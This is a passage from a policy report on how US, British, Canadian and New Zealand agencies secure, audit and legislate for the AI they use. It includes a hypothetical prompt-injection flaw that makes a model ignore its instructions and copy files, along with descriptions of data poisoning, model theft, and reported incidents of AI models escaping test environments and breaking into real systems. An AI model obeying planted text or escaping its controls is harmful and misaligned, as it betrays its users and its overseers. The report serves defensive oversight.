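That guidance, announced by the NSA (2026), offers ten practices for organisations that train and evaluate AI models. It covers how to prepare for, recognise, contain and report "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into another system. The guidance shows that specialists from an intelligence agency, a civilian security agency and a standards institute can agree on advice even when their authorities differ. Agreeing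 on who gives orders is harder, however, and the agencies could only encourage organisations to follow the guidance.

### One flaw, three users

A hypothetical case shows how these duties might work together. Suppose a company sells the same language model to three customers. A military command uses it on a classified network to summarise reports, an intelligence agency outside DOD uses it on a classified network to sort foreign news, and a civilian department uses it to help staff answer questions about benefits. An engineer at the civilian department finds that a short string of odd characters in a document makes the model ignore its instructions and copy out other files it can read. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has used this flaw.

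The civilian department must report security incidents to CISA under FISMA. The act defines an incident as an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate security rules, so a flaw that nobody has exploited may not qualify. The engineer would very probably tell CISA and the company anyway. CISA could then warn the NSA, but neither of the June 2026 documents requires it to.

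If someone at the military command found the flaw first, the report would go up through DOD to Cyber Command. The intelligence agency would report through channels under the DNI. Either report might be classified, because it could reveal what the organisation was using the model for. Somebody would have to remove those details before the civilian department's engineers could read it, and the documents do not specify who.

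The NSA might also find the flaw during its own testing. The agency both collects intelligence and protects US systems, so if a foreign government used the same model, some NSA staff might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The government has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, but its published charter dates from 2017, before the current generation of language models. It is hard to tell how officials would apply it to a weakness in what a model has learned rather than a mistake in its code.

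The Treasury's clearinghouse seems the natural place to collect these reports, but its remit is "software vulnerabilities" and patches, and the order does not specify whether a model's tendency to obey planted text counts as a vulnerability. There may be no patch to distribute, since the company might have to retrain the model or tell customers to limit which files the model can open.

Several people could order their own part of the government to stop using the model:

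- **The civilian department:** its head, or CISA through a directive that could cover every civilian agency.
- **The military command:** the secretary of defense, or Cyber Command as the defender of DOD's networks.
- **The intelligence agency:** its head or the DNI.
- **Both classified users at once:** the NSA director, as National Manager.

Under these arrangements, nobody below the president could give the order to all three users. If the intelligence agency were NGA, which belongs to DOD, both the secretary of defense and the DNI would have authority over it.

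None of these officials has clear power to make the company repair its model. They can rely on their contracts or threaten to take their business elsewhere. The administration forced Anthropic to restrict access to its models in June, so it has some means of compelling an AI company, but restricting access is different from ordering a repair.

The need for government approval could then delay the repair. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection against tampering and unwelcome updates, but when the company has a corrected model ready, the command and the intelligence agency may keep running the flawed one until somebody approves the change. The memorandum does not name the approver or set a time limit, although an agency could do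 both in its contracts.

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting, analysing and recovering from both malfunctions and attacks. The term never appears again, so the memorandum assigns the duty to no office. The definition may just be left over from drafting, and the classified annex or the joint security strategy might assign the work.

This account of the agencies' duties is based only on documents, so it shows where a warning might get lost, not that one has been. Officials at the NSA and CISA know one another and could settle much of this case in a phone call, and they may have secret or informal arrangements that work well. To find an actual failure, an investigator would need a real flaw and a record of who heard about it and when.

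### One lead or several

The imagined case suggests why a single lead might be attractive. A company that wants to report a flaw might reasonably approach NIST's centre, the NSA's centre, CISA, the Treasury's clearinghouse or, once it exists, Michael's reporting system. Each might assume that another had told the remaining customers. The NSPM-11 security strategy has three authors, who must consult three more departments, and four officials review it before publication. That process is slow when attacks change every few months. The Congressional Research Service also found that the executive order left roles unclear for some of the technical work, including the benchmark.

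The law makes it hard to put one agency in charge. Trump stated in both June documents that he was not impairing agencies' statutory authority, and merging their powers would require Congress to rewrite FISMA. There are also good reasons for the present boundaries. Many Americans would object to an intelligence agency giving orders about systems that hold their tax and medical records, and CISA should not know every use an intelligence agency makes of a model. The agencies' missions also differ. A benefits office can switch off a faulty assistant for a week with little harm, while a commander may decide during an operation that losing the tool is more dangerous than the flaw.

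A single lead might also make mistakes that nobody else could catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection to the NSA's role in the testing programme, where the agency's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that research centres already under government contract, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres would be independent of the AI companies, but many depend on DOD for money, so they may be less willing to contradict the NSA. Gathering details of many models in one place also gives foreign spies a better target.

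On balance, the case for separate authorities is stronger for giving orders, because the people who understand a mission should decide when its tools are too dangerous to use. But it should still be clear who passes on warnings. The government could require one office to receive every report of a serious flaw in a shared model, remove the secret details, and alert every agency that uses the model within a fixed time. Each agency would then make its own decision about the fix. The office would need a reliable list of which agencies use which models, but DOD's CDAO does not believe its own inventory is complete.

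## What independent commissions, research institutes and allied countries' reviewers found

In 2021, before the 2026 orders divided up the work, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in its *Final Report* that all US national security agencies should protect their AI in a consistent way. Congress had set up the commission, whose fifteen members were technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. Their report draws on research and expert judgement. The commissioners were not auditors, and neither are the research institutes that have studied the subject since.

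### The 2021 commission

In the chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the commissioners wrote that people who built and fielded AI systems had, with rare exceptions, treated protecting them as an afterthought. The chapter gives one figure on this point: in an outside survey, three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Because the figure comes from an outside survey, it is weak evidence about defence and intelligence agencies in particular.

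The commissioners also found no uniform effort to provide AI assurance across the national security agencies. Assurance means gathering grounds for confidence that a system will work as intended, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. The commissioners wanted dedicated red teams, and they wanted every agency to work out how an adversary could attack its main AI systems and how to defend them. Because few people had the skills, the commissioners suggested that DOD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider pooling these experts across the government.

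Some of the commission's other complaints closely resemble later audit findings. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners wrote that agencies had no common measures of whether an AI system could be trusted, and NIST officials told GAO much the same about tests in the April 2026 audit. They also wrote that departments and their overseers had trouble seeing into AI systems, as the Air Force later did with its suppliers' proprietary models. The commissioners advised agencies to use components that check incoming data, and DOD's inspector general later found that Advana did not routinely check its incoming data. Because the commission and the auditors used different methods, they are less likely to have misread the agencies in the same way.

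Two later studies dealt with what to do when testing cannot find every weakness. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) advised DOD to make attacks much more expensive for an adversary. One suggestion was data fusion, or combining several sources of information. A pattern on a camouflage net might fool a camera, but the adversary would also have to fool a radar. They also wanted DOD to have teams ready to detect and respond to attacks on its AI.

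The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concluded that the service could not test for every possible cyber breach of an AI model and so needed several layers of defence. It described strong cyber defence as the first line against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence does not stop evasion attacks, which involve no break-in.

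### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, studied how leading AI companies could protect their model weights from theft. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), introduced a scale of five security levels that later researchers have adapted.

RAND focused on model weights because they are the product of all the expensive work of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

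The RAND researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and ability, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They then listed ways to get at the weights, 38 in all according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. Most were included because somebody had used them in a real attack. The researchers also included some that experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said attackers had used in secret. They then estimated which class of attacker could carry out each method and proposed the protections an organisation would need at each level.

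The FAR.AI presentation *Security* describes five security levels. A system at level 1 can withstand only amateurs. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should protect an organisation that a state's hackers have made a priority target.

Interviews with 32 experts were a primary source of evidence. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, and four had previously done so. Six were government security specialists, six came from the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

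The estimates of what each class of attacker could do are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The levels are therefore informed judgements about how much protection is enough. RAND did not hire a red team to test whether an organisation at level 4 could keep out the attackers it was preparing for.

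RAND wrote the scale for AI companies, and a defence agency would have to adapt it. The researchers assumed that a model takes up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, and that customers need to reach it online. An image-recognition model like Maven's may be small enough to fit on a memory stick, but an agency can keep it on a classified network with no internet connection. RAND also left tampering out of its scope, so an agency could meet level 5 and still be running a poisoned model. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Congress has since told DOD to develop physical and cyber security requirements for buying AI.

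A thief may not need the weights if they can learn how to build an equally good model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They consulted experts, reviewed published work and identified 44 ways of stealing such knowledge. The work also produced five security levels, which RAND presents as a description of what protection would take. RAND leaves organisations to decide which knowledge needs that protection.

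Know-how is harder to protect than a file because an engineer can give it away in a short conversation, or a visitor can read it off a screen. The researchers mainly recommend compartmentalisation, splitting up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the top two levels, an organisation might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and might need government support.

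Intelligence agencies already work in much this way. An agency that tells fewer people how its model works reduces the risk of theft, but it also has fewer people who would recognise that another agency's problem affects them too. The American audits illustrate this drawback. Air Force officials told GAO that they struggled to find out how other components governed AI, even without strict compartments.

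### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

The Treasury's new clearinghouse focuses on patches, which may not be enough to secure AI. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability across the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to its user interface. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from how a model learns rather than from a mistake in its code. Engineers can only partly patch many of them.

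Alhajjar and colleagues rated weaknesses in training data as the greatest overall risk, since poisoned data can affect every later use of a model. They advised organisations to track where data comes from and to watch for odd behaviour once a system is running. Some DOD respondents could not tell GAO whether anyone would do this. The researchers also called for clear rules on how to classify AI weaknesses and add them to existing vulnerability lists.

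Their study covers generative AI in general, so it cannot show how many of the 31 classes affect a particular military system. But it ranks training data as the greatest risk, which makes the data rights problems GAO found look more serious.

Agencies already have advice on how to secure AI. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that recommends protections for a system based on answers to questions about it. The NSA and its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have jointly advised organisations, including those in defence, to introduce AI agents gradually and monitor them closely. Future auditors can measure agencies against this kind of guidance, but it is not evidence of what agencies are doing now.

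### What American practitioners worry about

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work on national security, 87 percent of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Their median government experience was ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and is also behind a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

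Seventy-two percent of respondents chose misuse by adversaries as a top threat from advanced AI, and 51 percent chose automated disinformation. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI came next, at 39 percent each. These practitioners were more worried about adversaries using AI than about attacks on their own AI systems. If senior officials share that view, it could help explain why so few reviews have looked at AI security.

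Respondents thought the biggest weaknesses in defending against AI threats were speed of response (59 percent), laws and regulations (48 percent) and coordination between government and companies (38 percent). This agrees with GAO's emphasis on organisation, although the question covered all AI-enabled attacks, not just attacks on AI systems.

The survey also asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Of the respondents, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system had been set up, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. They might be less confident now because, after the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in late July and August that models had taken actions against real systems during tests.

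The institute chose which kinds of people to approach, and more than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Their answers are a useful guide to what informed insiders believe, but they do not measure how secure any agency is. A typical programme manager might answer quite differently.

### Britain: no single owner

In Britain, MPs have reported coordination problems much like those GAO found. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) draws on an inquiry that a sub-committee began before the July 2024 election. The sub-committee received 22 written submissions and, in February and March 2024, questioned witnesses including a defence minister, senior Ministry of Defence (MOD) officials and staff from companies such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril.

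MOD's 2022 AI strategy stated that AI in defence had "no single overall owner". A policy unit and the Defence AI Centre shared the job of keeping the work coherent, while the armed services had their own AI centres. The trade association techUK was unsure whether the Defence AI Centre could require the services to follow a particular approach. Other witnesses did not know where it was based or whether it had a physical presence. A researcher from RAND Europe said the Navy, Army and Air Force sometimes worked separately on similar problems.

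The strategy had also required every major part of defence to respond within six months, either with its own AI plan or by giving AI a prominent place in other plans. Two and a half years later, the committee could not tell which parts had done so. Only the Army had published a full AI strategy. DOD's unfinished 2022 plan for Responsible AI raises the same problem: a central office can set tasks for the rest of a department without being able to get them done.

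The committee proposed a more centralised remedy than GAO did. GAO left DOD's federated approach in place and asked for a charter and a staffing plan. The MPs wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, Britain's most senior military officer, to take charge of transforming the armed forces, with AI as a major part of the job. They noted that the head of the Defence AI Centre was only a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier. Their recommendation largely followed the advice of Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, who had warned them against creating a separate senior post just for AI because he thought it would lead to conferences and abstract talk.

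The committee's findings concern governance. It examined whether Britain could develop and use military AI, and it urged MOD to take more risks and work faster. Working faster could help security, because a ministry that updates its software every few weeks can replace a flawed model sooner, but it could also harm security if nobody has time to test each new version. Several of the companies that gave evidence sell AI to defence customers and would benefit if MOD bought more of it quickly.

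Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the MPs' sub-committee, told the Commons that some of the information the sub-committee wanted had not been readily available and that it still had no clear picture of what MOD was doing with AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). An audit by the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see departments' records, would be a closer British equivalent of a GAO audit.

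### British assurance

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, returned to some of these problems in late 2025. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies, with support from a centre at Imperial College London that studies how to make British industries more competitive. As the title suggests, they were interested in creating a market for assurance services as well as in whether defence needed them.

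Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in the MOD's testing of technology in general, but called its assurance of AI "nascent" and "not mature". The ministry was short of technical experts and secure computing facilities, and some people in defence saw assurance as delaying delivery. The researchers also reported that some buyers may assume a system has already been through assurance. This would be a security risk, since the buyer might be the last person able to notice a tampered model.

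One interviewee, a government employee, thought the intelligence agencies generally did assurance well. One person's opinion is thin evidence, but the researchers also gave an example. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built a tool called Bailo that stores each model with a record card, and every card goes through a technical review and a policy review. GCHQ has published the tool's code so that others can use it.

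A register like this mainly aids governance, but it could also help security if the cards recorded where each model came from and which version was in use. Staff who learned of a flaw in a supplier's model could then find every copy. Publishing the code is also an easy way to share lessons, which the four American agencies in GAO's April 2026 audit were not set up to do. However, other interviewees said that information silos in government kept them from learning about their peers' good practice, so publication alone has evidently not solved the problem.

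Classification makes it harder to bring in outside testers. Companies that sell assurance often have limited access to training data or to details of how defence will use a system. They can attack the model from outside, but they cannot check data they have not seen for poisoned images. One interviewee wanted the government to set standards, companies to test their products against them, and the government to check the results. If the government had enough specialists, this would partly address other interviewees' complaint that suppliers were assessing their own products.

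The same institute led an earlier study of how to protect AI research in British universities from hostile states. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that awareness of the risks varied across the academic sector and that researchers had little incentive to follow existing security guidance. This gap in universities' security practice also matters to defence agencies that build on academic research. In early 2026, NGA's inspector general was reviewing how the agency protects the research it funds.

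### Canada: full access, no findings yet

Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has access to far more information than British MPs do. It announced its review in a letter dated 27 October 2025. The review covers how departments define AI, use it in national security and intelligence work, and govern it. Reviewers can ask for documents, briefings, interviews and access to systems. They intend to use the results as a baseline for later reviews and to identify gaps or risks that need more attention.

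The review covers an unusually wide range of organisations. More than 20 senior officials received copies of the letter, including the heads of the food inspection, nuclear safety and public health agencies. A review this wide could show whether several agencies rely on the same supplier, which is hard for an inspector general who covers only one agency to find out.

Deschamps's agency listed the review as in progress in December 2025 and does not appear to have published any findings since. Security is not one of the review's three subjects, but reviewers could examine it during the planned technical inspections. They might still have to leave the most useful details out of a public report.

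The public does know something about the systems involved. A Canadian Press article carried by CKOM described several, and it is easy to see how an adversary might approach them:

- **Malware detection.** The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, uses machine learning to recognise malicious software. An attacker could keep adjusting a program until the model passed it as harmless.
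- **Document search.** The foreign ministry has a tool that searches large numbers of documents and monitors new ones. If it relies on a language model, an adversary could plant instructions in a document it was likely to read.
- **Passports.** The passport programme uses facial recognition to help detect fraud, so a forger would have reason to look for altered photographs that fool it.

These scenarios are guesses, and the agencies may well have defences against all of them. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service told the news agency that it assesses the impact of AI tools it is considering, seeks legal advice and has people review the results. Those checks mainly concern governance and accuracy. A human reviewer would catch a bad translation more easily than a summary that omitted one sentence because of a planted instruction.

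In 2024, a federal advisory group asked the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they used and planned to use, according to CJME. Two of the agencies agreed that transparency mattered but said their work limited what they could disclose.

### New Zealand: a classified review with a public summary

Unlike Canada's reviewer, New Zealand's has published some results. Horsley (2026), the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, examined how the country's two intelligence agencies, the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) and the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), assess, approve and deploy AI systems. His public report, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, summarises the classified review without technical details.

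Horsley found that both agencies had approached AI cautiously. Neither let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it for tasks such as sorting large amounts of data so that a person could analyse the important parts. This finding was more favourable than those of most American audits, but the two agencies had also taken on less risk. DOD was using AI in hundreds of ways and was under orders to move faster.

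A tool that only sorts data could still mislead people. If an attacker got the model to rank an important message as trivial, an analyst might never open it. Human review protects much less against this kind of omission than against errors in what the model puts forward.

His criticisms were about record-keeping. Guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some records did not describe risks well enough. He wanted one authoritative, up-to-date source for each tool. An internal group of experts was working on a central register of systems and a framework for judging AI risks, but the framework was not ready when he wrote. These two small agencies had inventory problems like DOD's, though milder, which suggests that size is only part of the cause.

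The public summary does not report any test of whether an attacker could poison, steal or mislead the agencies' models. Horsley may have covered this in the classified report, which dealt with the agencies' controls in detail. He has also begun discussing with both agencies how his office will oversee their AI. He wants them to build in support for outside oversight now, while they are still early in adopting the technology. For example, an agency could keep a permanent log of changes to each model from the start, because an inspector would find it hard to reconstruct those changes later.

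## How Congress uses the findings

Nearly all the reviewers described so far can only recommend changes, but Congress can order them. In December 2025 it told DOD to write a cybersecurity policy for AI, and during 2026 its members proposed several more rules. Some of these closely match the auditors' findings, although lawmakers seldom say where their ideas came from.

### From a letter to a law

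A letter from members of Congress does not require anyone to act. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), they wanted NIST's AI centre to lead work on measurable security standards for advanced AI. They also wanted the centre, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to become federal test sites, and universities and private evaluators to take part in the testing.

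Most of the letter concerns commercial models in general. The request most relevant to agencies' own security is for standards covering the environments in which organisations develop, test and use advanced AI, so that AI agents cannot escape into other systems. An agency running agents on a classified network would need the same protection. The senators cited recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations, and the possibility that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice hundreds or even tens of thousands of such incidents for months.

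Hearings don't compel agencies to change anything either, but they put facts on the public record. In September, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that his group had investigated one of these incidents at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could say about parts of the work. Such limits matter when judging outside tests of models that defence agencies also use. Hearings can also mislead, as Senator Warner's remark about Mythos did.

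A committee that wants better evidence can call for an audit, often in the report that accompanies a bill. The report explains the bill and gives instructions to agencies and to GAO. These instructions are not law, but agencies have good reason to follow them because the same committee will write next year's bill. Congress can also require an audit by law, as it did when it told the intelligence agencies' inspectors general to examine AI.

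Congress can require an agency to collect and report the facts itself. This is cheaper than an audit and can cover a whole department, but the agency is describing its own performance. It may also fail to report, as the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office did in 2023.

Limits on spending are harder to ignore. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress restricted money for a large DOD effort to connect its command systems until the secretary of defense provides a framework to guide investment and measure progress. Limits on small sums can serve the same purpose. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill, set out in *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation now includes the CDAO.

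A statute has the most legal force because it binds future secretaries as well as the current one, and agencies cannot waive it. In practice, though, a deadline with no penalty may achieve less than a limit on funding. The AI security duties in section 1512 of the 2026 act, the main provision on the subject, carry no penalty for lateness.

### An audit that came back to Congress

GAO's October 2026 audit of Responsible AI shows how one of these tools can lead to another. A Senate committee asked for the audit, and two years later GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out recommendations from earlier AI audits.

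DOD concurred with all seven recommendations in GAO's 2022 audit of its AI strategy, but GAO still lists the one on roles and responsibilities as open more than four years later. If Congress wrote that recommendation into law, DOD would be legally required to do what it has so far only agreed to do. The law might also help settle disputes between offices, because each could refer to the same text.

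The legislative calendar slows Congress's response to the findings. The House and Senate armed services committees both approved their 2027 bills in early June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), four months before GAO published. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators could still have added provisions based on the findings before they released the compromise text in December, but the 2028 bill is a more natural place for them.

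If Congress passed that bill in December 2027 and gave DOD 180 days to act, as it did for the AI cybersecurity policy, the deadline would fall around June 2028, nearly four years after GAO began its audit. That delay matters little for a recommendation about who chairs a council, but it would matter a great deal for a finding about a weakness in a particular model, which the supplier would probably have replaced several times by then. Audits followed by legislation are therefore better suited to settling who is responsible for what than to fixing flaws in specific models.

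### The cybersecurity policy in the 2026 act

The NDAA is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year, so lawmakers attach many other measures to it. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. The fiscal year 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up AI adoption, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*.

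Section 1512 is the one most directly about AI security. The act became law on 18 December 2025, and the secretary of defense had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a policy for the whole department on the cybersecurity of AI and its "associated governance". The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists seven threats that the policy must address:

- malicious code hidden in a saved model file, which runs when somebody loads the model (a "model serialization" attack)
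- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks
- attacks through suppliers

Neither data poisoning nor evasion is on the list by name. Poisoning might count as tampering or as an attack through a supplier, depending on how DOD reads those words. Evasion is harder to fit in, because someone who paints a pattern on a missile launcher has not altered the model. The list begins with "including", so DOD may add both, but an office short of time could satisfy the text without doing so. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts among the risks under section 1512, though neither appears in the section's text.

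The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life; standards for testing, auditing and monitoring; the use of industry-recognised frameworks; and training. The requirement for monitoring standards addresses one of the clearest gaps found in GAO's October 2026 survey. However, DOD could write a standard that measures only average accuracy and does not require anyone to look for attacks.

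The policy could also change what auditors can report. Once DOD has its own binding policy on these threats, GAO or the inspector general can compare a system with the policy and report any shortfall as a finding, which is hard to do with NIST's voluntary catalogue. This may be the section's most useful effect, although it depends on how precisely DOD words the policy, since a line such as "Programmes should consider prompt injection" would give an auditor almost nothing to check.

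Congress also required the secretary to review how well DOD's AI security practices were working and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. According to AGORA's text of the section, the report had to identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI, recommend remedies and describe any further powers or money DOD needed. It also had to assess the risks of AI software that staff use without authorisation, a problem related to the unapproved programs that NGA's inspector general found on that agency's networks.

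Congress assigned the report to the secretary, who runs the department under review. It did not ask GAO or the inspector general to check his answers, and it did not require a public version. Committee staff could still compare the report with the audits. For example, if the secretary reported that monitoring was in place everywhere, GAO's survey would give staff a reason to ask how he knew.

### Other sections and the gaps they match

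The act contains several narrower duties. The table takes Congress's requirements from the Congressional Research Service's summary, and the gaps in the right-hand column from the audits and studies described earlier. A match between a requirement and a gap does not mean that the audit led to the law.

| Section | What Congress required | Related gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1507 | DOD must certify to Congress before it eliminates certain red teams and cyber assessment teams | Few people are able to attack a system and find its weaknesses |
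| 1513 | Physical and cyber security requirements for AI that DOD buys | Contracts that do not let an agency test or inspect a model |
| 1515 | AI in DOD's cybersecurity training | Staff who may not recognise an attack on an AI system |
| 1533 | A cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models | No common tests or measures |
| 6601 | NSA guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states | Weakly protected model weights and suppliers |
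| 6602 | A search for AI systems that several intelligence agencies could share, with policies and contract terms to match | Agencies duplicating one another's work |
| 6603 | Policies on public AI models in classified settings, and on testing standards | Agencies that rely on another agency's vetting |

Section 1513 probably has the most practical value, because DOD buys so much of its AI. A contracting officer who has to include security terms does not need to know that another agency had problems without them. GAO published its audit of AI purchases four months after the act, too late to have prompted the section, but the audit does suggest that Congress chose a real problem. DOD will still need scarce specialists to use whatever inspection rights the new terms provide.

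Section 1507 protects DOD's existing staff but does not add more. It covers red teams that support operational testing of DOD programmes, so a team with another purpose could fall outside it. A team may also be very good at breaking into networks but have little experience of deceiving an image-recognition model. The training in section 1515 might lead an analyst to report a suspicious summary, but a short course will not teach many people how to find a backdoor.

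The NSA's guidance under section 6601 resembles what RAND has written for AI companies. Congress asked for guidance, not a binding directive, so an agency could neglect it much as it can now neglect NIST's catalogue.

Sharing AI systems among intelligence agencies, as section 6602 encourages, should save money and let one careful security assessment serve several users. But a flaw in a shared system would affect all of them. If more agencies rely on other agencies' tools, as the DEA's intelligence office already does, somebody should keep a list of each system's users and warn them all about any problems.

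Section 6603 requires the testing standards to evaluate nine qualities, including performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness. The Congressional Research Service does not list security among them. The standards' writers could reasonably treat security as part of safety or trustworthiness, but they could also cover all nine qualities without testing the model against attacks.

Congress took a simpler approach to some foreign suppliers. Section 1532 bars DOD from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. An auditor can check compliance with a ban more easily than with a policy on prompt injection, provided the agency knows what AI it has. However, a banned model might still arrive undisclosed inside another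 product.

### An incident-reporting programme in the 2027 bill

House Armed Services Committee staff released draft text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* in May 2026. The draft contains three AI and cybersecurity sections that bear on gaps auditors found. Its section 1512 covers a different subject from section 1512 of the 2026 act.

House section 1501 would create a single programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DOD. The secretary would designate an official to receive the reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. That official would decide whether each problem needed a department-wide, programme-level or local response. For the most serious class of problems, DOD would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any protective measures were in place before continuing to use the system.

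The draft's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that nobody has exploited. In the earlier example of one language model sold to three customers, FISMA might not have required anyone to report the flaw. Under House section 1501, a military command that found the flaw would have to tell the designated official promptly if it could materially affect the mission or the system's integrity. The official could then alert every other part of DOD that used the model.

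The draft does not require anyone to pass the warning to CISA, a civilian department or an intelligence agency outside DOD, so two of the three customers in that example would still depend on somebody choosing to tell them. This is partly because an armed services committee wrote the draft. Those committees oversee DOD, and a duty covering all three customers would involve other committees.

The drafters seem to have considered why people stay silent. Military personnel, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all report in good faith without being punished for it. The programme would also have to provide timely access to logs and information about the model, which investigators often need and a supplier might otherwise treat as its own property.

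DOD would also send Congress an annual report from 2027 to 2031, in unclassified form with an optional secret annex. It would count incident reports by the level of response they required. These figures would improve on the present public record, but the draft's definition of an "incident" covers accidents as well as attacks, so the total would be a poor measure of security unless DOD counted the two separately. The total might also rise only because staff had become more willing to report.

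### One accountable official, and thirty days to deploy

House section 1502 would require the secretary of defense to review the DOD offices responsible for cybersecurity and name one official accountable for the security of the department's information networks. Congress would receive a briefing within 45 days and a report within 90, and all changes would have to be complete within a year. The report would have to state who holds each responsibility now, who would hold it after the changes, and whether a law requires the current arrangement.

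That list alone could be valuable, given the dispute between the CDAO and the CIO over cloud systems containing AI. The draft names five offices or commands for the review, including the CIO and Cyber Command but not the CDAO. The secretary may add others, and it would be odd to leave out the CDAO, but as written the review could finish without settling this dispute, the one that matters most for AI.

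House section 1512 would have the CDAO set up a framework for putting new AI systems on DOD's shared platforms. The goal, which is not a fixed deadline, is to do this within 30 days of a system's public release. The framework would include adversarial testing, checks on suppliers, and a registry of each system's versions and security status. If staff kept the registry properly, it would help with the incomplete inventory that GAO first reported in 2022. It would not cover software belonging to a single weapon or programme, because the draft applies only to platforms that several parts of DOD use.

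The same section would require the CDAO to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update these systems, and to report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day target. It includes no matching measure of how many flaws the tests found or how many turned up later. Having to report its speed every year would give the CDAO some reason to shorten the tests, and Congress would not see the effect in the figures it receives.

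The framework would also let officials reuse earlier security paperwork. This makes sense for a server that has not changed, since examining it again for every model wastes time. Reuse is riskier for a new version of a model, because its weights may behave differently even when everything around them is the same. The draft requires DOD to maintain security standards and to align the framework with sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act, so the rapid route is at least not supposed to bypass them.

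### What the committee asked to hear about

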